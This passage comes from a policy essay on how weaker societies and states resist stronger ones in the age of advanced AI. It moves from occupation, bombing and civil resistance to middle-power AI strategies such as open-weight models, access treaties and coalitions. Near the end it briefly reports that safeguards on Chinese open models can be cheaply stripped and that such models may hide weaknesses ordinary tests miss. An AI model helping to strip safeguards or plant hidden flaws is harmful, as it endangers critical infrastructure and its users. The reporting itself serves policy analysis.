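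The results also overstate how often the weaker side won, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. He included only wars with about a thousand battle deaths a year, which leaves out countries that gave in at once, such as Denmark, which surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940. His ratio measures people and soldiers but not technology, so it provides little direct evidence about an AI gap. A society can also win such a war and still suffer terrible losses. Perhaps two to three million Vietnamese died in the war against the United States.

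Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people to feed and inform them, and a ruthless enemy can attack both. Russia spent decades trying to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, whose fighters ambushed its columns and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859. In South Africa, Britain put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft expects guerrillas to lose against an enemy willing to use such methods, so their success depends partly on the stronger side's restraint.

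### Bombing and surrender

An attacker might try to break a society's will from the air without occupying it. Iran's government has so far survived such a campaign, which fits the historical record. *Bombing to Win* (Pape 1996) examined air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that bombing works best when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, and that bombing meant to make civilians suffer almost never forced a government to give in. *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape's 2022 article about the book, uses Vietnam as an example. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam from supporting guerrillas in the South. The 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians but helped bring the North to negotiate, because the North was by then fighting with a large conventional army that needed supplies and could not easily hide.

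Lower morale doesn't necessarily lead to surrender. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which interviewed German civilians in 1945, found that bombing had badly damaged their morale but that they mostly kept working. People in a ruined city depend on the government for food and shelter, and in a police state they have little chance to demand peace.

Statistical findings are similar. Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) studied attempts to use air power to force concessions between 1917 and 1999. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of the 53 attempts (36%) succeeded. Horowitz and Reiter found that success was more likely if the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Attackers failed more often when they demanded a change of leadership.

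Pape's critics think he sets the standard for success too high. In *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, Venable and Lukasik (2021) point out that he counts a campaign as successful only if the enemy gives in long before complete defeat. By that standard the bombing of Germany failed, although it badly damaged the German war economy. They also argue that Serbia became more willing to give up Kosovo in 1999 once NATO bombed targets deep inside the country. Pape thinks the threat of a ground invasion mattered more. Still, Venable and Lukasik agree with him that bombing civilians to turn them against their leaders is unlikely to work.

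A small country that is already losing on the ground is easier to frighten. On 14 May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 850 people. The Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch army surrendered that evening.

### Refusing to cooperate

People can also resist without weapons. In 1942 the Norwegian Nazi leader Vidkun Quisling ordered teachers to join a new organisation that would bring his ideas into schools. Most refused. The authorities arrested about 1,100 of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but they had nobody to replace the teachers with, and Quisling gave up the plan.

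The best-known evidence on nonviolent resistance comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory (Harvard Gazette, 2019). *Why Civil Resistance Works*, their 2008 article, reported that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They argued that peaceful campaigns attract more people, that shooting unarmed protesters often increases support for them, and that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when nobody is trying to kill them. Peaceful campaigns also seem to be less deadly. Chenoweth found that mass killings occurred in 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones between 1955 and 2013 (Waging Nonviolence, 2017). This may be partly because people take up arms where the government is already killing them.

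The comparison with violence is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data behind the 2011 book that grew out of the article. They found misreported results and conclusions that changed with modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They think the data fail to show a large general advantage for nonviolence, but they do not think it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they replied with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's website, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The comparison is difficult because people are more likely to protest peacefully where they think the government might give way, so a higher success rate may partly reflect easier opponents.

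A foreign occupier is usually a harder opponent. The 2011 book reported only a slight advantage for nonviolence in campaigns with territorial aims, such as ending an occupation. Stephan and Chenoweth also note that resisters may have less leverage if they differ from their opponents in language, religion or culture. For example, a conscript is less likely to refuse an order to shoot at people whose language he doesn't understand.

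Civil resistance has also become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) examines a larger set of 628 campaigns up to 2019. About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010, while the success rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. For the narrower group of mass movements for democracy, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab now estimates that governments have defeated about 90% since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements for relying too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Campaigns have also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. But cleverer repression, which Chenoweth treats as a lesser cause, could be the reason crowds are smaller. If so, better surveillance could shrink them further.

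### Keeping a country running

Any kind of resistance is harder without water or heat. Finland and Sweden therefore plan for what Sweden calls total defence, which gives wartime tasks to ministries, companies and households as well as the army.

Finland has shelters for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. A government agency stores grain and fuel, and drug companies must keep three to ten months' supply of many important medicines. These stocks would help the country survive a blockade of the Baltic Sea, which carries most of its trade, and keep hospitals working while it found other routes. Sweden let much of its own system lapse after the Cold War and began rebuilding it in 2015. Every resident aged 16 to 70 can be called on to help in a war. Because Swedes rarely use cash, the government advises households to keep some at home in case cards stop working, and the central bank has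 pushed for card payments that work offline.

Taiwan is much more exposed. It imports about 96% of its energy, makes nearly half of its electricity from gas, and can store only about eleven days' supply of gas. In February 2023, ships cut both internet cables to its Matsu islands, and 14,000 people had little or no internet for about fifty days. Taiwan has since improved its microwave links and bought satellite capacity, and in 2024 President Lai Ching-te set up a committee to prepare all of society for emergencies. More satellite links would let the government keep talking to its people and its allies, but they wouldn't protect the island's gas supply.

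Ukraine had to improvise to keep essential services running during the war. On 17 February 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion, its parliament let the government store official data abroad. Amazon brought in suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials filled with tax, property and other records and sent out through Poland. By the end of the year Amazon held about ten million gigabytes of Ukrainian data. Russia hit a government data centre with a missile early in the war, but Ukraine could still pay pensions and prove who owned which house. Banks later set up a network of branches with generators and satellite links, so customers could get cash during blackouts. In March 2022 Ukraine also connected its power grid to the rest of Europe's, so it could import electricity after Russia bombed its power stations.

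A population also has to know whether its government is still fighting. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to surrender. Officials had already warned people to expect such a fake, and Zelensky denied the message within minutes. Sweden prepares for similar deception by sending every household a booklet stating that any report of an end to resistance is false.

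These measures are far cheaper than a frontier model, and most of them need no AI. But some create new dependence. Storing Ukraine's records on American servers makes them safer from Russian missiles but more vulnerable to a decision in Washington. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Backups also run out. A generator with three days' fuel works very well in a storm but offers little protection against an enemy that can keep the grid down for a month.

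### An occupier that needs nobody

The hardest test for a resilient society would be an occupier that needs no local workers and only a few thousand of its own people. No such occupier exists, but it would have robot soldiers and drones that patrol without human pilots. Its AI would monitor every phone call, recognise every face on the street and run the ports, mines and offices.

In the earlier example, the occupier lost 10 a year when people withheld three-quarters of their cooperation. If machines cut *k* from 0.8 to 0.1 and *H* from 50 to 10, the occupier would gain 82.5 a year despite the same resistance. It would still gain 80 if everyone withheld all cooperation.

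The political pressure that Mack described would mostly disappear if robots replaced soldiers and police, because no conscripts would die and a very rich country could easily afford the expense. In 1995 James Quinlivan, a RAND researcher, estimated that controlling a determined insurgency takes about 20 soldiers and police for every thousand inhabitants, or 200,000 for a country of ten million. If robots did this work for $50,000 each a year, they would cost $10 billion a year, about a tenth of what the United States spent each year at the height of its war in Afghanistan.

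Strikes would also lose most of their force. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr district in January 1923 to collect unpaid war reparations, German miners and railway workers refused to work. The occupiers brought in thousands of their own railwaymen and gradually got more coal out. The German government paid the strikers, which helped ruin its currency, and it called off the resistance in September. An occupier with capable robots could replace all the strikers much sooner.

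An occupier's machines would not change sides out of sympathy for a crowd. The only people who could still refuse orders would be the occupier's engineers, officials and commanders, who would be few and far away. Resisters might jam the machines or hack them, but hacking would require good AI of their own or help from someone who had it.

AI would make hiding from the state harder, though perhaps not impossible. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people and used well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million citizens. AI could do much of the listening and reading. People could still meet without phones, pass notes and cover their faces, but a system that tracked everyone's routine would flag such behaviour as suspicious. China's campaign against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang combined cameras, phone searches and predictive software with mass detention. The region also advertised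 roughly 100,000 new police and security jobs in about a year. This suggests that surveillance technology has so far added to the work of police instead of replacing them.

Of the things that make a society hard to subdue, help from outside would hold up best against an occupier with much stronger AI. A neighbouring country could shelter fighters and a government in exile if it was itself safe from the occupier. If pictures of atrocities got past the occupier's control of the networks, they could still lead other states to impose sanctions, but sanctions would matter only if the occupier still needed foreign trade. The occupier's machines would also need power, spare parts and communications, which resisters could attack. How much these attacks would weaken the occupier depends on how easily its factories could replace what it lost.

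Morale might survive too. People could go on teaching their language at home and despising the occupier for generations. Such defiance has ended many occupations because the occupier eventually needed something from the people. An automated occupier still couldn't win their sincere loyalty, but it might succeed if it only wanted them to stay off certain roads.

### When the attacker wants the land

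Some attackers don't want the population's obedience. In September 2023, after blockading the area for nine months, Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a day. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within about a week. Azerbaijan said they were free to stay, but it did not need them to run the territory, so they could gain nothing by threatening to leave or refusing to work.

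A society can try to deter a stronger state by making itself less valuable to conquer. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine tunnels that carried German coal to Italy. Historians disagree about how much this deterred Hitler, who also benefited from Swiss banks and factories. The method works better for tunnels and chip factories, which are useless once destroyed, than for farmland or ore deposits. To spoil those, the defenders would have to ruin their own country, and the attacker could still repair the mines later. Advanced AI might also weaken the deterrent by speeding up repairs and making the attacker less dependent on skilled workers who had fled.

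Shelters, food stocks and evacuation plans would still save lives, especially if they gave allies time to act. Records kept abroad would preserve people's claims to their homes. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States never recognised the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept working there for half a century. All three regained their independence in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart, but an occupier with a lasting lead in AI might never become that weak.

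## What states without leading AI can do

Resisting an occupier is a last resort. Long before that, a state without leading AI can bargain with a stronger state if it has something the stronger state wants and can withhold it.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that AI could take this bargaining power away from most countries. He assumes that AI keeps improving and that American developers take most of the gains. Countries without a frontier developer would still get richer, but they would fall so far behind that they would have little to offer the leaders in AI and no say in what those leaders did. They would also face AI's risks, because criminals and foreign competitors can use AI against a country that has none. In hacking or financial trading, a defender's model has to keep up with the attacker's.

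Access is already uneven. Leicht notes that Anthropic's first list of Mythos users, in April 2026, included no foreign firm or government, which gave a few American firms a two-month head start. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) adds that Anthropic later extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the June order cut those institutions off.

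Leicht's argument depends on it becoming harder to follow the leading AI developers. He expects this because chip costs keep rising and Chinese firms may stop publishing their models. So far, however, the best open-weight models have stayed less than a year behind the leading models.

### What they still hold

| Asset | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips, South Korean memory | A cut-off doesn't stop chips that are already running |
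| Minerals | Congolese cobalt, Chilean lithium | Buyers can open other mines or switch materials |
| Energy and building sites | Gulf gas, Kenyan geothermal power | Many countries offer the same thing |
| Data and industrial skill | German and Japanese factories, Indian drug makers | The leader can build its own factories |
| Markets | The European Union's 450 million consumers | Shutting out foreign AI also hurts local firms |
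| Territory | Ports and military bases | A stronger state might take it |

The Netherlands shows how hard such an asset can be to use. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced lithography (chip-printing) machines out of China, largely because the United States asked it to. If the Dutch stopped shipments to American chip factories, the United States could block exports of the machines' light sources, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. American data centres would meanwhile keep running on the chips they had.

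Such an asset is therefore better for discouraging a cut-off than for winning new concessions. Winter-Levy still considers it valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. A threat to use such assets would also be more believable if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made it together.

### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski separate the ability to train a frontier model, which they think is out of reach for nearly every state, from control over running one. A government has that control if it keeps a model's weights on its own machines, in its own country, with staff who can operate them. They recommend combining this with five other measures, so that a state never depends on only one:

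1. Negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models.
2. Keep open-weight models as a fallback.
3. Share computing centres with neighbouring states.
4. Train people and give them reasons to stay.
5. Keep paying for ordinary cyber security.

The costs are modest. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national computing for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, or AI chips, which would cost about $2–3 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster. That many chips could serve a ministry's analysts but not a whole country.

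They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to practise switching to the fallback. A state should store the model weights itself, because a foreign government can close a hosted service as easily as it closed Mythos.

Even a well-funded state that follows this approach remains far from the frontier. Britain's public AI computing grew about tenfold in a year, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The hardware is also foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so new data centres mostly shift the dependence to another part of the supply chain. This is still an improvement, because chips that a country already owns would keep working for years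 if foreign supply were cut off.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should concentrate on adopting frontier AI in government and the economy, where they could compete and even lead. This would help against economic decline, but it does less to protect them from a hostile state with better models.

### Siding with a producer state

A state can get good AI by offering a producer something the producer needs. American developers are short of electricity and places to build, so Leicht suggests that other countries host their data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. If the United States broke the deal, it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Forethought adds that a country could adopt American AI so widely that losing its business would hurt the developers, and buy shares in them once they are listed.

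Among states without leading AI, the United Arab Emirates has done the most to build AI capacity. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It has also accepted American limits on its dealings with China.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks Europeans who took this approach would give American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks, and end up more dependent than before. Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower is sometimes the most rational choice, especially for a state in acute danger, but warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

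Caffarra's objection is strongest if the host gets nothing it can keep after losing access. If a company had 5% of its computing power in one country, the host could cut the electricity and take that 5% offline. Washington might accept that loss in a crisis, and the host would lose its own access at the same time. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers in June 2026, but it still obeyed the order.

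### A guarantee in writing

A treaty could make it harder for a state that produces leading AI to withdraw other states' access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies if the producer breaks its commitments. The money involved would be small, but the producer would probably want concessions on bases, trade or China.

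Britain's experience with American missiles is a good precedent for states that would rely on an ally's AI. In 1960 Britain abandoned its own missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy an American one called Skybolt. It also let American submarines use a Scottish loch. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead, under an agreement signed in 1963. Britain put the missiles on its own submarines, where the United States could not switch them off.

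The equivalent for AI would be a copy of a frontier model's weights in a guarded building in the ally's country. Developers would resist, because every copy gives spies another chance to steal the model. The ally could more easily get a promise of online access, but that promise would be much easier to break.

Leicht warns in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that economic ties may be enough only while AI is mostly a civilian technology. If a state needed nearly the best AI to stop an attack, the AI's producers might guard it as closely as their most secret weapons.

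### Building a model at home or with others

National programmes can do well at supporting AI for local languages. India's government, for example, supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, for use in health and education. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study of India and the United Arab Emirates, concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they don't have to simply depend on the United States or China.

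Leicht thinks trying to become self-sufficient in AI would be harmful. If a government made its companies use a weaker local model, their products would cost more, and they would soon need protection from foreign rivals as well. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which Europe is not. The argument applies less to a government that pays for a reserve model and lets companies buy whichever models they like.

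Allied democracies could afford to build a frontier model if they pooled their money. Leicht has guessed that it would cost a group of them about $500 billion over four years. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly $35 trillion a year, so the project would take less than 0.4% of their output. Getting the technology would be harder than funding the project. They would need millions of American-designed chips, and probably American coding models to work at a competitive speed, and the US government could refuse to supply either.

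Airbus is the best example of European governments working together to catch up with an American industry. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A similar AI project would have to succeed several times faster, against competitors that release new models every few months.

### Open weights for defenders and attackers

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a cut-off, and they let a small country's security staff do work the country could not otherwise afford. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed-model developers did not sign it.

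The argument against open-weight models is that attackers can download them too. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, says that removing a Chinese model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

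Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to compare these effects. Suppose a group that can't get a model directly finds an equivalent elsewhere after an average wait of 1/λ years. Releasing the model today raises the group's chance of having one *t* years from now by

e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

In Commey's baseline, well-equipped attackers wait an average of 1.05 years to get an advanced AI model, and scattered defenders wait 1.43 years. An open release would raise the attackers' chance of having the model one year from now by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Petty criminals, who have almost no other way to get it, would gain nearly 100 points. A release gives the most help to those with the fewest alternatives, including both a rural hospital and a teenager with a grudge. Commey finds that each of four policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release,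 is best under some assumptions.

One of the four gives chosen defenders the model first and publishes it later. If they need 1/μ years on average to put their protections in place, and publication follows after *T* years, the chance that they finish before both publication and the strongest attackers is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)*T*</sup>).

With three months for the defenders and a six-month delay, the head start has a 74% chance of success if attackers wait an average of 1.05 years. The chance falls to 55% if they wait only four months, about as long as Moonshot took to match Mythos 5 after the June order. Even a successful head start does not help a country whose defenders are not on the list.

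### Does an open model create a new dependence?

A House Homeland Security Committee report compares Chinese AI models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The report warns that removing the models could also take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The models can be harder to trace than a radio mast because a company may rename a model and build it into another product.

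The companies in the report do not seem completely dependent on Chinese AI developers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash estimates that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months. The congressional committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

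Two other risks, hidden weaknesses and lost access to new models, are harder to dismiss. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A hidden weakness in a model that checks a power company's software could be very useful to an attacker. The committee also reports that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. A state would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated. If its fallback model was six months behind the leading models when the releases stopped, and the leaders kept improving, it would be thirty months behind two years later.

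American rules could also cut US allies off from the Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports in July that Washington was considering restrictions on them. If those restrictions extended to allies, the US government would control both an ally's main supply and its fallback. The House report proposes that Americans build competitive open-weight models, which would give dependent states a second source.

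### Defending together

States without leading AI can pool their defences, which costs less than pooling AI models. They can share information about newly discovered software flaws, buy weapons together and send specialists to whichever state is under attack. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. But if an attacker hit ten of these states in the same week, each would need its specialists at home.

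European support for Ukraine shows that allies can partly replace a stronger state's help. When the United States nearly stopped giving Ukraine new aid in 2025, European governments raised theirs enough to make up much of the difference. But they could not fully replace American intelligence, which Washington stopped sharing for about a week that March, and they had to buy Patriot interceptors from the United States because they made too few comparable ones themselves. An alliance of states without leading AI would have the same problem if all its members relied on one supplier's model.

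### A coalition to limit the most powerful AI

A coalition of states could try to stop anyone from building AI powerful enough to dominate the rest, whereas the other measures help a state cope with having weaker AI. Its members might agree not to build such AI, open their data centres to inspectors, and refuse chips, machines or trade to countries that didn't join. Members would lose some of AI's benefits and risk American or Chinese retaliation.

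States without leading AI could help check some limits on AI development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can work under constraints that independent auditors verify. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could act as neutral verifiers of an agreement between the great powers. For example, the United States might accept Swiss inspectors more readily than Chinese ones.

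States have little existing law to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that only the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the official testing bodies had the power to act on their findings.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. The treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021 and has more than seventy members, but none of the nine nuclear states has joined. A coalition that controlled chipmaking equipment would have more influence than the treaty's members had, because the leading AI states still need its products. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep meaningful choices if they act together. Gideon Rachman is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026),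 because these countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis.

### Two imagined states

A hypothetical American ally has five million people, a $400 billion economy, no nuclear weapons, a hostile neighbour and a deep harbour that the US Navy uses. It could spend $300 million, less than 0.1% of its annual output, on its own computing centre and a testing team. It could also ask for guaranteed access to frontier models when the harbour agreement is due for renewal. It should store several open-weight models, but might keep the Chinese ones off its main systems to avoid a dispute with the US.

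Joint defence suits this country well, because its neighbours face the same enemy. Campaigning to limit American AI would be risky for a state whose survival may depend on an American promise to fight. The country would be safer joining a group that larger allies had already formed. Its biggest weakness is that these measures do little to protect it from the United States. President Trump has demanded Greenland even though Denmark has been a loyal ally for decades.

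A non-aligned country of 250 million people with large nickel mines and cheap electricity could buy models from both producers, host data centres for both and threaten to favour one over the other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, cooperate with each side on chosen subjects and help write rules that both can accept. This country could do the same. It is also big enough to train an older type of model and to lead a coalition for limits on AI, and because it is non-aligned, it would not endanger an alliance by doing so.

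Nobody has promised to defend a non-aligned country, and neutrality gets harder as the rivalry between the leading AI powers becomes more military. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that sees AI as a military resource will guard it from third countries too. The non-aligned country might then lose access to both sides' best models. Stored model weights would matter more to it than to an ally, which could ask a friendly government for an exception.

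### How the choice depends on the gap

Winter-Levy recommends that states choose a strategy based on how fast AI is advancing and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. The table compares the options for three sizes of gap.

| Option | A few months | A few years | Widening without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with a producer | Helpful, though the price may be too high | Probably the quickest way to get good AI | Works only while the leader wants it to |
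| Access treaty | Protects against sudden cut-offs | Very valuable, but hard to enforce | The leader loses little by breaking it |
| Open-weight models run at home | Work well for most purposes | Keep basic services going | Little protection from the leader |
| Pooled frontier model | Poor value for most states | Might narrow the gap if chips are available | Too late unless it started early |
| Joint defence | Strong | Gains time | Weak, unless nuclear deterrence still holds |
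| Coalition for limits | Hard to find support | More support, but less time | Could help only if limits were already in force |

If the gap stays at a few months, the imagined ally's $300 million is well spent, and neither country needs its own frontier model. If the gap grows to a few years, old models can still run a tax office but can't be trusted to protect a power grid from the leading state. Both countries would then need outside help. The chipmaking states would have their greatest influence at that point, because the leader would still depend on their machines.

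If the gap keeps widening, the leader may learn to make those machines itself. It might then no longer need the ally's harbour or the non-aligned country's nickel, or it might be able to take them. A coalition would have to bring its limits into force before then, while many governments still saw a gap of only a few months.
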